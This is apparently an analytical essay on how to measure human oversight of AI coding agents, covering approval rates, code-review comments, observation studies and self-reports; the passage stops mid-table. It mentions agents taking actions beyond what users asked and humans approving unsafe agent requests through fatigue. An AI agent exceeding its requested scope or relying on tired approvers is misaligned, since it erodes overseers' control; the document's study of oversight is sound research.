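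Anthropic's figures for its own staff go the other way. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic treats this fall as good news, because people needed to intervene less, and it treats the rise in interruptions among experienced users as good news too, because it suggests vigilance. Both readings can be right, but if a rise and a fall are equally welcome, the count alone can't be doing much of the work. The reading of the staff figures is better supported, since Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. (Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.)

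Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less time. If each intervention took two minutes, the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 per session would save about four minutes. But if the agent had learned to handle the easy problems and the remaining ones took four minutes each, intervention time would rise from 10.8 minutes to 13.2.

Experienced users probably do some monitoring, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it and can't show how much they do. A better test would be how soon people interrupt after the agent first goes wrong. If experienced users stopped it within a minute and new users took ten, the difference would be hard to explain unless experienced users were watching more closely.

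### Approval rates

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a system that hands most of these decisions to an AI model, reports that users accept 93% of these permission prompts. It also warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A 93% approval rate could result from either fatigue or careful review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 70 of them bad, and a careful user rejects exactly those 70. The approval rate is 93%. Now suppose that only 20 are bad and an inattentive user rejects 7% of requests at random. The approval rate is still 93%, but the user approves 18 or 19 of the 20 bad requests. A researcher can't tell these two users apart without knowing which requests were bad.

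In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 agent requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt that only briefly described the action, participants approved 91.7% of the safe requests and 55.0% of the unsafe ones.

Unsafe requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary work. If 1% of requests were unsafe, the same people would approve 91.3% of all requests, while missing over half of the unsafe ones. If they caught every unsafe request, they would approve 90.8%. That difference of half a percentage point would be hard to notice on a dashboard.

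People can also pay attention and still be unable to tell whether to approve a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, and reading the prompt for longer wouldn't show what that code does.

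It isn't always obvious which requests are bad. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment went beyond what the user had asked for. Among participants who set rules, 148 such actions went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them at the time. Some of these people may not have been paying attention, but others may have been happy for the agent to do a little extra.

This matters when companies use past approvals to decide what an agent may do in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. If a tool turned them into a standing permission, the agent could spend months taking actions that someone approved only because they were tired.

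The 93% also covers only prompts that reached a person. It leaves out the sessions with the least checking, because users who have turned on full automatic approval answer no prompts. If the quickest approvers all switched to automatic approval, the approval rate among everyone else would probably fall, and oversight would look stricter even though people were doing less of it.

### Too many decisions for the time available

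A count is much more informative when it is too high for careful review to have fitted into the working day. ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. Cigna's monthly scorecards alone would have been almost enough to reveal the problem, because they listed how many claims each doctor had handled through the system. Former Cigna doctors said these figures were denials.

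One doctor had 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Those months contain about 42 working days, or 336 hours at eight hours a day, which leaves at most ten seconds per claim even if the doctor did nothing else. Two colleagues had more than 80,000 and more than 63,000, which leaves at most about 15 and 19 seconds per claim. This calculation requires no timestamps or idle threshold, and even sixteen-hour days would raise the first doctor's limit to only 20 seconds.

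The times were damning because they could be compared with what the job required. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect an insurer's doctors to examine patient records, review coverage policies and apply their own expertise, which nobody can do in ten seconds. Former employees also said that the doctors saw no patient records, and one former doctor described clicking through 50 claims in ten seconds. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

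No single minimum time suits all approvals of agent actions. One second may be plenty for a request to run a project's tests but far too little for a request to delete a database. An auditor therefore needs to set a minimum for each kind of action, ideally before looking at the data. An average across all approvals could look alarmingly short because most requests were trivial, or look fine because a few long breaks raised it despite hundreds of instant approvals.

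A lack of complaints would not have been reassuring in Cigna's case, because the company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a denial of this kind. The patient in ProPublica's report kept appealing over a $350 blood test, and seven months after the test an outside doctor found it had been medically necessary.

### Comments on code

Code review leaves a fuller record than approval prompts, because reviewers can comment on individual lines. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) used this record to look for signs that people are paying less attention as AI writes more code. They analysed pull requests (proposed code changes) in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026.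 The projects accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 changes in each quarter.

To identify AI-written changes, the researchers looked for traces such as a line stating that a coding agent had generated the code. By the last quarter, 17% of proposed changes had such traces. Many tools leave none, so 17% is a minimum and the "non-AI" group also contains some AI-written code.

The last two rows of this table follow from the paper's monthly totals. All columns exclude a small group of very high-volume accounts.

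| | No AI detected, early 2024 | No AI detected, June 2026 | AI detected, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes reviewed by another person | 77% | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per 1,000 lines fell by 54% for changes without detected AI use, and by June 2026 the rate for changes with detected AI use was 64% below the early 2024 figure. Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests reduced attention, but most of the fall comes from changes getting longer. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about 24%, with almost no difference between changes with and without detected AI use.

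Which measure is better depends on whether the extra lines needed reading. The line counts include automatically generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers may reasonably skip. If these account for most of the extra lines, comments per change is the fairer measure. If the extra lines are ordinary code, reviewers are making fewer comments on more material, which is worrying. Fewer comments could mean that people are paying less attention, but they could also mean that the code has improved or that automated reviewers now catch the small things people used to point out.

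The review rates have a similar problem, because they depend on how the changes are weighted. In June 2026, people reviewed 71.2% of AI changes and 78.8% of other changes, counting every change equally. Weighting each repository by its number of core contributors makes the rates 78.1% and 78.2%.

An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Core contributors | Non-AI changes | AI changes | Share reviewed, both kinds |
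|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 40 | 900 | 100 | 80% |
| Project B | 10 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Both projects treat AI changes the same as other changes. But when every change counts equally, the review rate is 77% for non-AI changes and 65% for AI changes, because half of the AI changes come from the project that reviews a smaller share of its changes. Weighted by contributors, both rates are 74%.

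The unweighted figures are the right ones for judging how much unreviewed AI code gets accepted. The weighted figures are better for judging whether a typical team is more lenient towards AI code, and they show no sign of this. However, they are less precise, with 95% confidence intervals of 73% to 82% for AI changes and 75% to 82% for the others, so a gap of a few points could still exist.

The high-volume accounts are more worrying. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. Their share of all accepted changes rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of their changes that another person reviewed fell from about half to around a fifth. Part of the drop comes from repositories that joined the sample later; among repositories active throughout, the rate in June 2026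 was still 44%. The paper selected these accounts by volume and didn't check whether they used AI. Still, a missing review is easier to interpret than a short one, because we don't have to guess how much attention a reviewer paid, only whether someone looked at the code without leaving a record.

### Approval without understanding

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless". They start from a 2024 statement by a group of AI scientists that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Requiring approval is meant to let a person refuse. Someone who doesn't understand a change can't tell when to refuse, so their approval meets the wording of the rule without serving its purpose. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to become a problem well before AI produces anything too difficult for experts,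 because there will be too much of it to read.

The word "meaningless" seems a little strong. People regularly approve work they only partly understand, and that can be reasonable if the change is easy to reverse or somebody else on the team understands it. The standard the paper proposes allows for this. Auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work, without AI help, and the team would pass if at least one of them could explain each important part. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If the team failed, any release that depends on the work would stop until they fixed the problem. Nobody has tried these audits at an AI company yet.

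Time data can support the argument when reviews are as short as Cigna's, but longer times are poor evidence of understanding. Hossain and colleagues' experiment illustrates this because they both tested comprehension and recorded how long people took.

| What participants saw | Median time per decision | Comprehension | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 57.1% | 55.0% |
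| Exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 67.9% | 43.3% |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 38.6 s | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 33.2 s | 81.7% | 24.2% |

In the first three rows, the groups that took longer also understood more, but they had more information to read. The group in the last row had the same facts as the group in the third, took about five seconds less and scored higher on comprehension. With 20 people per group, the difference in comprehension could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra time improved understanding. People in the third group probably spent some of their time working out what the log meant.

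Review time also depends on the reviewer's expertise. An engineer who designed a system may understand a change to it in two minutes, while a newcomer may read for an hour and still misunderstand it. A company that required a minimum review time would penalise the engineer and approve of the newcomer. It would also encourage people to leave the review window open until the time was up.

Review times are more useful for deciding whom to question. Auditors can examine only a small share of a company's work, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest choosing some of it by warning signs such as shorter review times. The average reviewed change in June 2026 was over 600 lines long. Someone who approved a change of that size a minute after opening it would have had to read more than ten lines a second, so an auditor could reasonably start by asking them what the change does.

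## Observing supervisors at work

An observer sitting beside that engineer could have seen whether they scrolled through the change or left it open while they answered email. Observation fills many of the gaps in logs and counts, but it takes a lot of the observer's time, and people may work differently while someone watches them.

Frederick Taylor and Frank and Lillian Gilbreth developed the time-motion study in the early 20th century to make industrial work more efficient. The Gilbreths first used it in health care in 1914, according to *The potential of task-shifting in scaling up services*. Much of the practical guidance now comes from hospitals. Work sampling dates from the 1930s, when the British statistician L. H. C. Tippett used it in textile mills.

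### Running a study

The first step is to define the categories of activity. *A Practical Guide to Using Time-and-Motion Methods to Monitor Compliance* describes a study of Tanzanian labour wards in which the categories were exhaustive (every action fitted somewhere) and mutually exclusive (no two could happen at once). For people who supervise AI agents, the activities from instructing to correcting, plus "other work" and "unclear", are a good start. Observers also need rules for borderline cases. If the developer clicks the new export button to see whether it works, someone has to decide beforehand whether that counts as reviewing the agent's output or as ordinary testing.

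It helps to define categories by what an observer can see, such as "agent's window in front, no typing or scrolling" rather than "monitoring carefully". The final report should also include these definitions. *How do we use the time?*, a study of psychiatric nurses, notes that researchers have run and reported time-motion studies so differently that their results are hard to combine.

*Mapping nurses' activities in surgical hospital wards* recommends involving the staff and their managers, training the observers well and running a pilot. For *The Road to Developing Standard Time for Efficient Nursing Care*, 14 observers each practised for at least one eight-hour shift, and the researchers then split the working day into blocks of about two hours so that nobody got too tired to observe properly. Observers also have to understand the work, because someone who has never used a coding agent will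 struggle to tell a prompt from a code comment.

Observers can watch continuously or look in at random moments. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous study in which one observer followed 20 emergency doctors for a shift each and tapped a tablet whenever the doctor changed tasks, which produced 150 hours of data. Continuous observation shows how long each activity lasts and what follows it. Observations at random moments can only estimate the share of time spent on each activity, but they let one observer cover a whole office.

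In the export button example, 54 random moments would on average find the developer doing hands-on work 19 times, glancing at the agent once and answering email 34 times. Multiplying those shares by the 54 minutes of elapsed time gives the right number of minutes for each activity. But these moments wouldn't show that each approval request waited three minutes for an answer, because measuring a wait requires its start and end times. The moments should also be random, because an observer who comes at ten past every hour may repeatedly catch, or repeatedly miss, something that happens hourly.

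People often do two things at once, and observers need a rule for this too. Suppose that in one hour a developer spends 40 minutes on a call and 30 minutes reading an agent's output, with ten minutes of overlap. The observer could record only the activity that seems to have most of the developer's attention, which would put reading at 20 to 30 minutes. Henreid and colleagues did this, and their observer switched the recorded task as the doctor's attention seemed to shift. The observer could instead record both activities, but these would add up to 70 minutes, so the overlap has to be reported as well. The Tanzanian researchers chose not to record multitasking, to avoid overburdening their observers.

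In studies of AI oversight, recording both the main activity and any simultaneous one seems worth the effort. Background monitoring mostly happens while the person is doing something else, so recording only the main activity would leave most of that monitoring out of the data.

### Checking that observers agree

If two observers label the same work differently, at least one of them is wrong or the categories are unclear. The usual check is to have both label the same stretch and calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

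kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here are two invented pairs of observers, each labelling 100 ten-second segments as "reviewing" or "not reviewing":

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "reviewing" | 6 | 6 |
| Only the first observer does | 4 | 0 |
| Only the second observer does | 4 | 8 |
| Neither does | 86 | 86 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
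| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.56 |

In pair 1, each observer chose "reviewing" for 10% of segments. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both have chosen "reviewing" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both "not reviewing" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. They actually agreed on 92% of segments, which gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. Raw agreement was high mainly because most segments were obviously not reviewing.

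On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 indicates moderate agreement between observers, and 0.61 to 0.80 indicates substantial agreement. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which uses the scale for X-ray readings, notes that the boundaries are arbitrary. The nursing observers with the eight-hour practice shifts reached 0.72. If observers may give a segment several labels, they need a different version of kappa, such as the "fuzzy kappa" in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*.

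Kappa isn't enough by itself when the aim is a total in minutes, so it makes sense to report each observer's totals too. Both observers in pair 1 put reviewing at 10% of the time, though they often disagreed about when it happened. In pair 2, the first observer put it at 6% and the second at 14%.

### How many observations to make

For work sampling, the standard formula for the number of observations is

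n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the share of time the activity is expected to take, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). If reviewing probably takes 9% of the time and a margin of two percentage points is good enough, n is 1.96² × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.02², or about 787. In an eight-hour day, the result would be something like 43 minutes of reviewing, give or take ten.

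Halving the margin of error to one percentage point quadruples the number of observations needed, to about 3,147. Short activities also require many observations. Approving took the developer one minute out of 54, or roughly 2%, so a margin of two points would be useless because it is as large as the share itself. A margin of half a point would require about 3,000 observations.

An observer who passes ten desks four times an hour makes 40 observations an hour and would reach 787 in about 20 hours. But the formula assumes that the observations are independent, and these wouldn't be. Two looks at the same person five minutes apart will often catch the same activity, so the second adds little. People also have habits. If one of the ten reads every line and another reads nothing, observing those two again mostly confirms what the observer already knows.

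Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of observations per person and ρ (rho) measures how alike observations of the same person are. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike than observations of different people, to 1, when they are identical. If ρ is 0.05 and the average is 9%, individuals typically differ from that average by about six points. With 100 people, 13 observations each would then be enough, or 1,300 in total. With only ten people, no number of observations would be enough, because the margin for supervisors in general would never fall below about four points.

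If those ten people are the entire team and the study is only about them, the differences between them don't bias the estimate as long as the observer looks at each of them equally often. The observation times should still be well spread out.

van Hassel, van der Velden and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the precision of a time-sampling-based study among GPs*, worked through this problem with real data. They had sent 1,051 Dutch family doctors a text message at a random moment in every three-hour period for a week, asking what they were doing. The doctors worked 45.2 hours a week on average, with a margin of 0.67 hours. The choice of doctors alone accounted for a margin of 0.60, so the choice of moments added very little.

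They also calculated that a margin of one hour would take 300 doctors with a message every three hours, or 100 doctors with a message every hour. The second figure looks too optimistic, because it treats sending each doctor three times as many messages as equivalent to having three times as many doctors. More messages don't reduce the differences between doctors' working hours. Scaling the 0.60 to 100 doctors gives almost two hours, and more frequent messages could remove only part of that. It is usually better to observe more people than to observe the same people more often.

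### METR's screen recordings

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* provides the most detailed published record of how people divide their time while working with AI. In this METR trial, developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. They recorded their screens while working on real tasks from their own projects, and people hired by METR labelled 128 of the recordings, totalling 143 hours, at a resolution of about ten seconds.

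The 27 detailed categories included some for AI use, such as writing a prompt, waiting for the output, reading it, and cleaning up code the developer had accepted. Others covered ordinary coding, testing, thinking, stepping away from the computer and doing something unrelated. Labellers had to know how to program and have used Cursor, the code editor with built-in AI that most of the developers used. The instructions settled some borderline cases. For example, a stretch in which someone wrote code for more than half the time counted as writing, and reading had to last around 30 seconds to count separately. Labellers who couldn't tell what was happening were to write "unknown".

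METR checked one in ten submissions and offered a $250 bonus for accurate labels. The bonus is a reasonable incentive, but METR doesn't report kappa or any other measure of agreement between labellers, so it is hard to know how much the results depend on who did the labelling.

METR kept 74 recordings (84 hours) for analysis. It removed any in which a developer had used AI on a task where it was forbidden, any that were broken for more than 10% of their length, and any whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. In the 44 remaining recordings where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. Compared with developers working without AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a somewhat larger share idle, with no activity on the screen.

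In an hour of work, 9% is a little over five minutes. This understates total oversight because it excludes writing prompts. It probably also excludes much of the testing of AI-written code, since the labels for testing don't distinguish who wrote the code. Developers used no AI in 16.4% of the 44 recordings, even though they were allowed to. If the 9% is an average over all 44, the average for recordings with AI use was nearly 11%.

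The 4% is even harder to interpret. One developer said larger changes took the AI a couple of minutes, and another said he spent time on Twitter while he waited. A labeller could reasonably have called the time on Twitter either "waiting" or "unrelated". If many chose "unrelated", some of the extra idle time was spent waiting for the AI.

The sample also leans towards short tasks. Labellers started with the shorter recordings so that they could finish more of them, so the 128 recordings make up only 29% of the hours in the trial, which had 246 tasks. Developers also often didn't record small changes they made after a colleague's review. The 20% rule is sensible for removing faulty recordings, but the remaining 74 can't establish that developers report their time accurately, because METR had already removed the clearest disagreements.

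These shares come from work with the tools of early 2025, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Agents now work alone for much longer, so the shares of time spent waiting and reviewing could easily be different. The method is much less dated than the numbers, so anyone planning a new study should get the expected share for the sample size formula from a pilot, not from METR's 9%.

### Programmers who labelled their own sessions

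The programmers in the 2022 Copilot study *Reading Between the Lines* labelled their own sessions, so they could rely on memory, whereas METR's labellers had to guess what the developers were thinking. Each programmer worked on a set task for up to 20 minutes, then watched the recording and picked a label for each segment. The recording had already been split at each moment when a suggestion appeared or the programmer accepted or rejected one.

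Five of the twelve labels were specific to working with Copilot: checking a suggestion, accepting a suggestion intending to check it later, waiting for a suggestion, writing a prompt, and editing a suggestion. The other seven were thinking about new code, writing it, editing one's own code, writing documentation, looking things up, testing, and not thinking about the code. On average, checking suggestions took the most time (22.4%), followed by writing new code (14%). Waiting for suggestions took 4.2%, and the five Copilot activities together took 51.5%.

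Those shares are now out of date, because people don't check a half-hour agent run the way they checked a line of suggested code. They also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for checking. Differences that large correspond to a ρ of about 0.1, so the 0.05 in the sample size example may well have been too low.

Programmers sometimes check an AI's suggestion after accepting it. When they accepted one intending to check it later, they did so immediately afterwards 53% of the time. They spent an average of 3.3 seconds checking each of these suggestions before accepting it, and 15.2 seconds in total once later checking was included. A log that stopped timing at acceptance would have missed more than three quarters of the checking time. The same could happen with agents if people approve a change first and read it properly once it is in their own editor.

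Labelling your own work is tiring. The programmers chose about one label for every five seconds of work, which would come to nearly 6,000 labels in an eight-hour day. People also have to do the labelling within minutes, before they forget what they were thinking, so the researchers kept the tasks short. The researchers also point out that different people may use the same label differently. Some checking was undercounted because each segment got only one label and typing took priority. If someone checked a suggestion and then started writing in the same segment, the whole segment counted as writing.

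### Letting AI label the screen

Labelling by hand is too slow for a whole company, so Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies use an AI system to look at each researcher's screen and sort the activity into categories. Some categories would cover the research itself, such as writing code, designing experiments and going to meetings, and others would cover prompting AI, reviewing its output and debugging its behaviour. The company would report the average and median share of time spent on each category and track them over the years.

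They rate the idea as moderately feasible because someone still has to build the software and address employees' privacy concerns. They expect it to get easier as AI improves. That seems right, given how well Nguyen and colleagues' software recognised tasks in a small test on clinicians' screens.

Even a small error rate matters when an activity takes up little of the day. Suppose reviewing takes 10% of the time, and the software recognises 90% of it but mislabels 5% of everything else as reviewing. The software will report 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%, or 13.5%. If reviewing then doubles to 20%, it will report 22%, so a rise of 100% will look like a rise of 63%. A company can correct for this by having people label a random sample of the same screens by hand, but it would need to repeat the labelling whenever the tools on those screens change.

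Chan and colleagues note that the software would miss mental effort and off-screen thinking, and they list several other limits. More time on a task doesn't mean better work. It may be hard to combine results from people with different skills who work on different problems. The share of time spent on each task can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if a company transfers ten engineers to a team that audits old code, the share of time spent writing code will fall even if AI does the same amount of work as before.

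### How being watched changes the work

People who know they are being watched may behave better than usual, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. It is hard to measure because researchers need to know what people do when nobody is there. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026, *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*) measured it in a German intensive care unit by fitting the hand sanitiser dispensers with Wi-Fi, so that each one recorded every use, and then having a student openly observe ten morning sessions.

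The student saw staff clean their hands on 70% of the occasions when they should have. Rahe and colleagues compared dispenser records from mornings with and without an observer, and estimate that the usual figure was about 53%. It may have been lower. Dispenser use averaged 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the student there and 2.6 without, a drop of a third, which would imply about 47%. Hand cleaning returned to its old level as soon as the sessions ended.

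Two details are useful for anyone planning to observe AI supervisors. First, the observer's standing seems to matter, because a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80% to 85% in the same unit over the years. Second, staff used sanitiser more often when the student was counting, but not more thoroughly, since the amount per use hardly changed.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a similar gap in São Paulo. An electronic system recorded 70.6% compliance when a human observer was present, and an enhanced version recorded 40.3% when it monitored the rooms alone. These figures are a little less comparable because the second covers the whole day and night. However, *Validation of the Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT) method* reports evidence against such an effect in intensive care. Observers in that study were timing tasks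 in general rather than checking whether staff followed a rule, which could explain the difference.

Reading a change before approving it is like hand cleaning in that people know they should do it, it takes time, and they often skip it when they are busy. Someone observing whether people review AI output will therefore probably see more reviewing than usual. The size of the effect in hospitals shouldn't be applied to offices, but the German method can be, with an agent's log in place of the dispensers. If approvals take a median of 14 seconds while an observer is in the room and 10 seconds in other weeks, the observed approval times are about 40% too high. Because people may review more when they are watched, an outsider is a better observer than the supervisors' manager.

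People may also idle less when they are being observed. *Time is of the essence* acknowledges that the junior hospital doctors it followed may have avoided personal activities while someone shadowed them, by an amount the study couldn't measure. METR's developers generally said that screen recording and the other changes to their routine didn't affect them much, though they might not have noticed a small effect. Because METR recorded work both with and without AI, its finding that idle time was higher with AI is more trustworthy than its estimate of the exact amount.

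### Watching or daydreaming

Even a perfect recording of normal behaviour would not solve Olsen and Goodrich's problem of telling concentration from daydreaming. Suppose two developers each look at an agent's window for ten minutes, one following every step and the other thinking about something else. As long as the agent makes no mistakes, neither developer does anything, so they look the same to an observer. The difference would show only if something went wrong, and that may not happen for days.

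METR's instructions had a label for a person who "appears to be thinking", but even a better observer can't confirm this from a screen recording. Two labellers who both see a still screen and write "thinking" will have excellent agreement, but both could be wrong. Probes and eye tracking can help somewhat.

It is better to report oversight time as a range, because giving a single figure means guessing whether someone facing the agent's window was paying attention to it. Suppose an observer records an hour in which someone spends 6 minutes writing instructions, 12 minutes scrolling through output, 15 minutes facing the agent's window without touching anything and 27 minutes on other work. Hands-on time was 18 minutes. Oversight time was between 18 and 33 minutes, depending on how much of the 15 minutes the person spent paying attention to the agent.

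The programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* could choose between "checking a suggestion" and "not thinking" because they knew which they had been doing. *Mapping nurses' activities in surgical hospital wards* passes on the advice that trained observers are normally less biased than workers reporting on themselves, but that asking the workers can be better when the work is mostly mental.

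## Asking supervisors how they spend their time

Supervisors usually know what they were paying attention to, while an observer can only guess. But they have to answer from memory, and they may interpret the question differently than the researcher intended.

### Four questions that sound alike

Surveys about AI and time often run four questions together:

| Question | What the person has to do |
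|---|---|
| How long did this task take? | Remember when it began and ended, and decide whether to count the time the agent worked alone |
| How was your week divided? | Remember several days, sort them into categories and make the shares add up |
| How long would it have taken without AI? | Imagine doing work that never happened |
| How much more valuable was your work? | Imagine a period without AI, in which other tasks might have come first, and judge what it would have been worth |

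The export button in the earlier example took 54 minutes of elapsed time, including 20 minutes of oversight. Those 20 minutes are under 1% of a 40-hour week. The developer might guess that building the button by hand would have taken 90 minutes. By that guess, the work was 4.5 times faster if they count only oversight time, or 1.7 times faster if they count all the elapsed time. If no customer wanted the button, the developer's work was no more valuable than before.

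Researchers could use a log or an observer to check how long the task took and how the week was divided, but they can't check the guess of 90 minutes, because the developer built the button only once.

AI can increase the speed of work far more than its value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 90% of the week on ordinary work and 10% on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic could truthfully report being 3.9 times faster. But they would never have spent three weeks on a website, and it may have added very little to the research. AI did not speed up the tasks they would have done anyway. A question about speed therefore has to specify which tasks it covers, and METR suspects that people often answer for the tasks they did with AI, which gives the higher figure.

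### Task entries, diaries and typical weeks

People can report their time at the end of each task, at the end of each day, or in one answer about a typical week.

Supervisors have to remember the least when they record their time at the end of each task. This works well if tasks have a clear end and the person handles them one at a time, which is less and less true of people who run several agents. Someone who rounds to the nearest quarter of an hour will record 20 minutes of oversight as 15 and a seven-minute task as zero. Task entries also leave out work that belongs to no particular task, such as maintaining a file of base instructions.

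In a time diary, people account for a whole day in order. The National Academies' *Time-Use Measurement and Research* (2000) describes diaries that people fill in during the day and others that they fill in afterwards by recalling a designated day. A diary includes the work between tasks, and since the entries have to fit into the day, time wrongly added to one activity has to come out of another. But people tend to leave out very short activities. The developer's three approvals took a minute in total, and hardly anyone would split an "email" entry to record them. A single day may also be unusual, so a diary study needs many days from many people.

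Asking supervisors about a typical week is the cheapest approach, but it relies most on memory. They have to decide which weeks are typical, recall many short episodes and average them. Schwarz (2007), a psychologist who studies survey answers, argues that better interviewing can reduce some errors, but that the limits of autobiographical memory leave little room for improvement. He suggests asking people what they are doing now.

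It helps to ask supervisors about a recent period. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared logs with the answers of 495 teenagers. The logs showed an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. When asked about the past year, the teenagers gave an average of 1.44 hours, but when asked again just after the logging period, they gave 1.63. Changing the period made the average much more accurate, though some of the teenagers may have paid more attention to their phone use because they knew it was being logged, and an accurate average can hide large individual errors.

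Facebook (2020) tested several ways of asking people how long they use its service. Error was lowest when the question covered time per day over the past week. The company still recommends that researchers have people read the figure off a built-in tool instead of estimating it. Supervisors of AI agents can often check a record too, because the agent's history shows when a session began.

Asking about a shorter period doesn't always produce more accurate answers. *Measuring Time at Work* (1998) describes a study in which Rodgers and others compared workers' reported hours with a manufacturing company's records. The correlation was 0.61 for hours worked last week and 0.72 for hours worked over the year, and the workers showed no sign of exaggerating. But most of them were full-time union members, who presumably had a fixed schedule to go by, whereas people who read an agent's output have no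 schedule for doing so.

Even records made on the spot can be inaccurate. In *A comparison of self-reported and observational work sampling techniques* (Ampt, Westbrook and colleagues, 2007), nine Australian nurses noted what they were doing whenever they received a random reminder. Observers later sampled nurses' work in a similar way. Documentation made up 19% of the nurses' own records but only 8% of the observers', while patient care made up 33% of the nurses' records and 40% of the observers'. The shares for breaks, medication and clinical discussion were about the same. Perhaps a nurse who was washing a patient couldn't respond until she was back at her desk, by which time she was doing paperwork. The two parts of the study covered different weeks, so some of the difference may be real, but that seems unlikely to explain why documentation more than halved.

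### How accurate the answers are

The largest body of evidence is about phones and social media. *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis, combined 66 comparisons of people's answers with logs, covering about 52,000 participants. The average correlation was 0.38, where 1 would mean that the answers followed the logs perfectly. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in actual use account for only about 14% of the differences in reported use.

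Parry and colleagues also looked at 49 comparisons between average answers and logged averages. The average answer was within 5% of the logged average in only three, too high in 23 and too low in 23. Overall, people reported 1.21 times the logged amount, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 1.54, so it isn't clear that people generally overestimate. Researchers therefore have no standard correction to apply to everyone's answers.

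The paper's explanation is that people find it hard to recall things they do often, in short bursts, and alongside other activities. Supervising agents fits that description fairly well. The comparison is imperfect because people may remember their paid work better than their scrolling, and logs sometimes count an app running in the background as use. Still, developers probably don't know how many minutes they spent reading agent output last month.

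Studies of work show that people can accurately estimate how long they work in a day but badly misjudge how long they spend on parts of it. In *Four minutes for a patient, twenty seconds for a relative* (2010), Becker, Kempf and colleagues had a medical student follow German hospital doctors for a full working day each. The doctors then estimated how long they spend on different activities each day.

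| Minutes per day | Doctors' estimate | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Total working time | 644 | 659 |
| Documentation | 226 | 148 |
| Talking with patients | 133 | 79 |
| Talking with relatives | 43 | 6 |

The doctors' estimates of the total length of their working day were off by only 15 minutes. But the three activities add up to 402 minutes (62% of the day) in their estimates and 233 minutes (35%) in the observations. If the estimates had been right, the doctors would have had only four hours left for everything else, including the two and a half hours they spent in discussions with colleagues.

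The method may explain part of the gap, because when a doctor did two things at once, the student usually counted only the one that started first. That could account for some of the missing documentation time, but probably not for a sevenfold difference in time with relatives. A survey of AI supervisors could easily have the same problem. If it asks only about reviewing, approving and correcting, each answer may look plausible even though together they leave no time for the rest of the job.

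Embarrassment may explain some wrong answers better than poor memory does. In *Design, application and testing of the Work Observation Method by Activity Timing* (2009), Westbrook and Ampt asked 27 nurses to rank ten kinds of task by time and compared their rankings with 250 hours of observation. The rank correlation was 0.69, but it rose to 0.94 when social time, which included meal breaks, was left out. The nurses had ranked social time last, but it came fourth in the observations. Westbrook and Ampt think the nurses expected others to see it as wasted time. For the same reason, developers might underreport the time they spend on Twitter while an agent runs and overreport the time they spend reading carefully.

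### Good rankings and wrong averages

Like logged-in time in the intensive care study, people's answers can rank them well and still be wrong on average. Here are invented figures for three supervisors who took part in two surveys:

| Minutes of review per day | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
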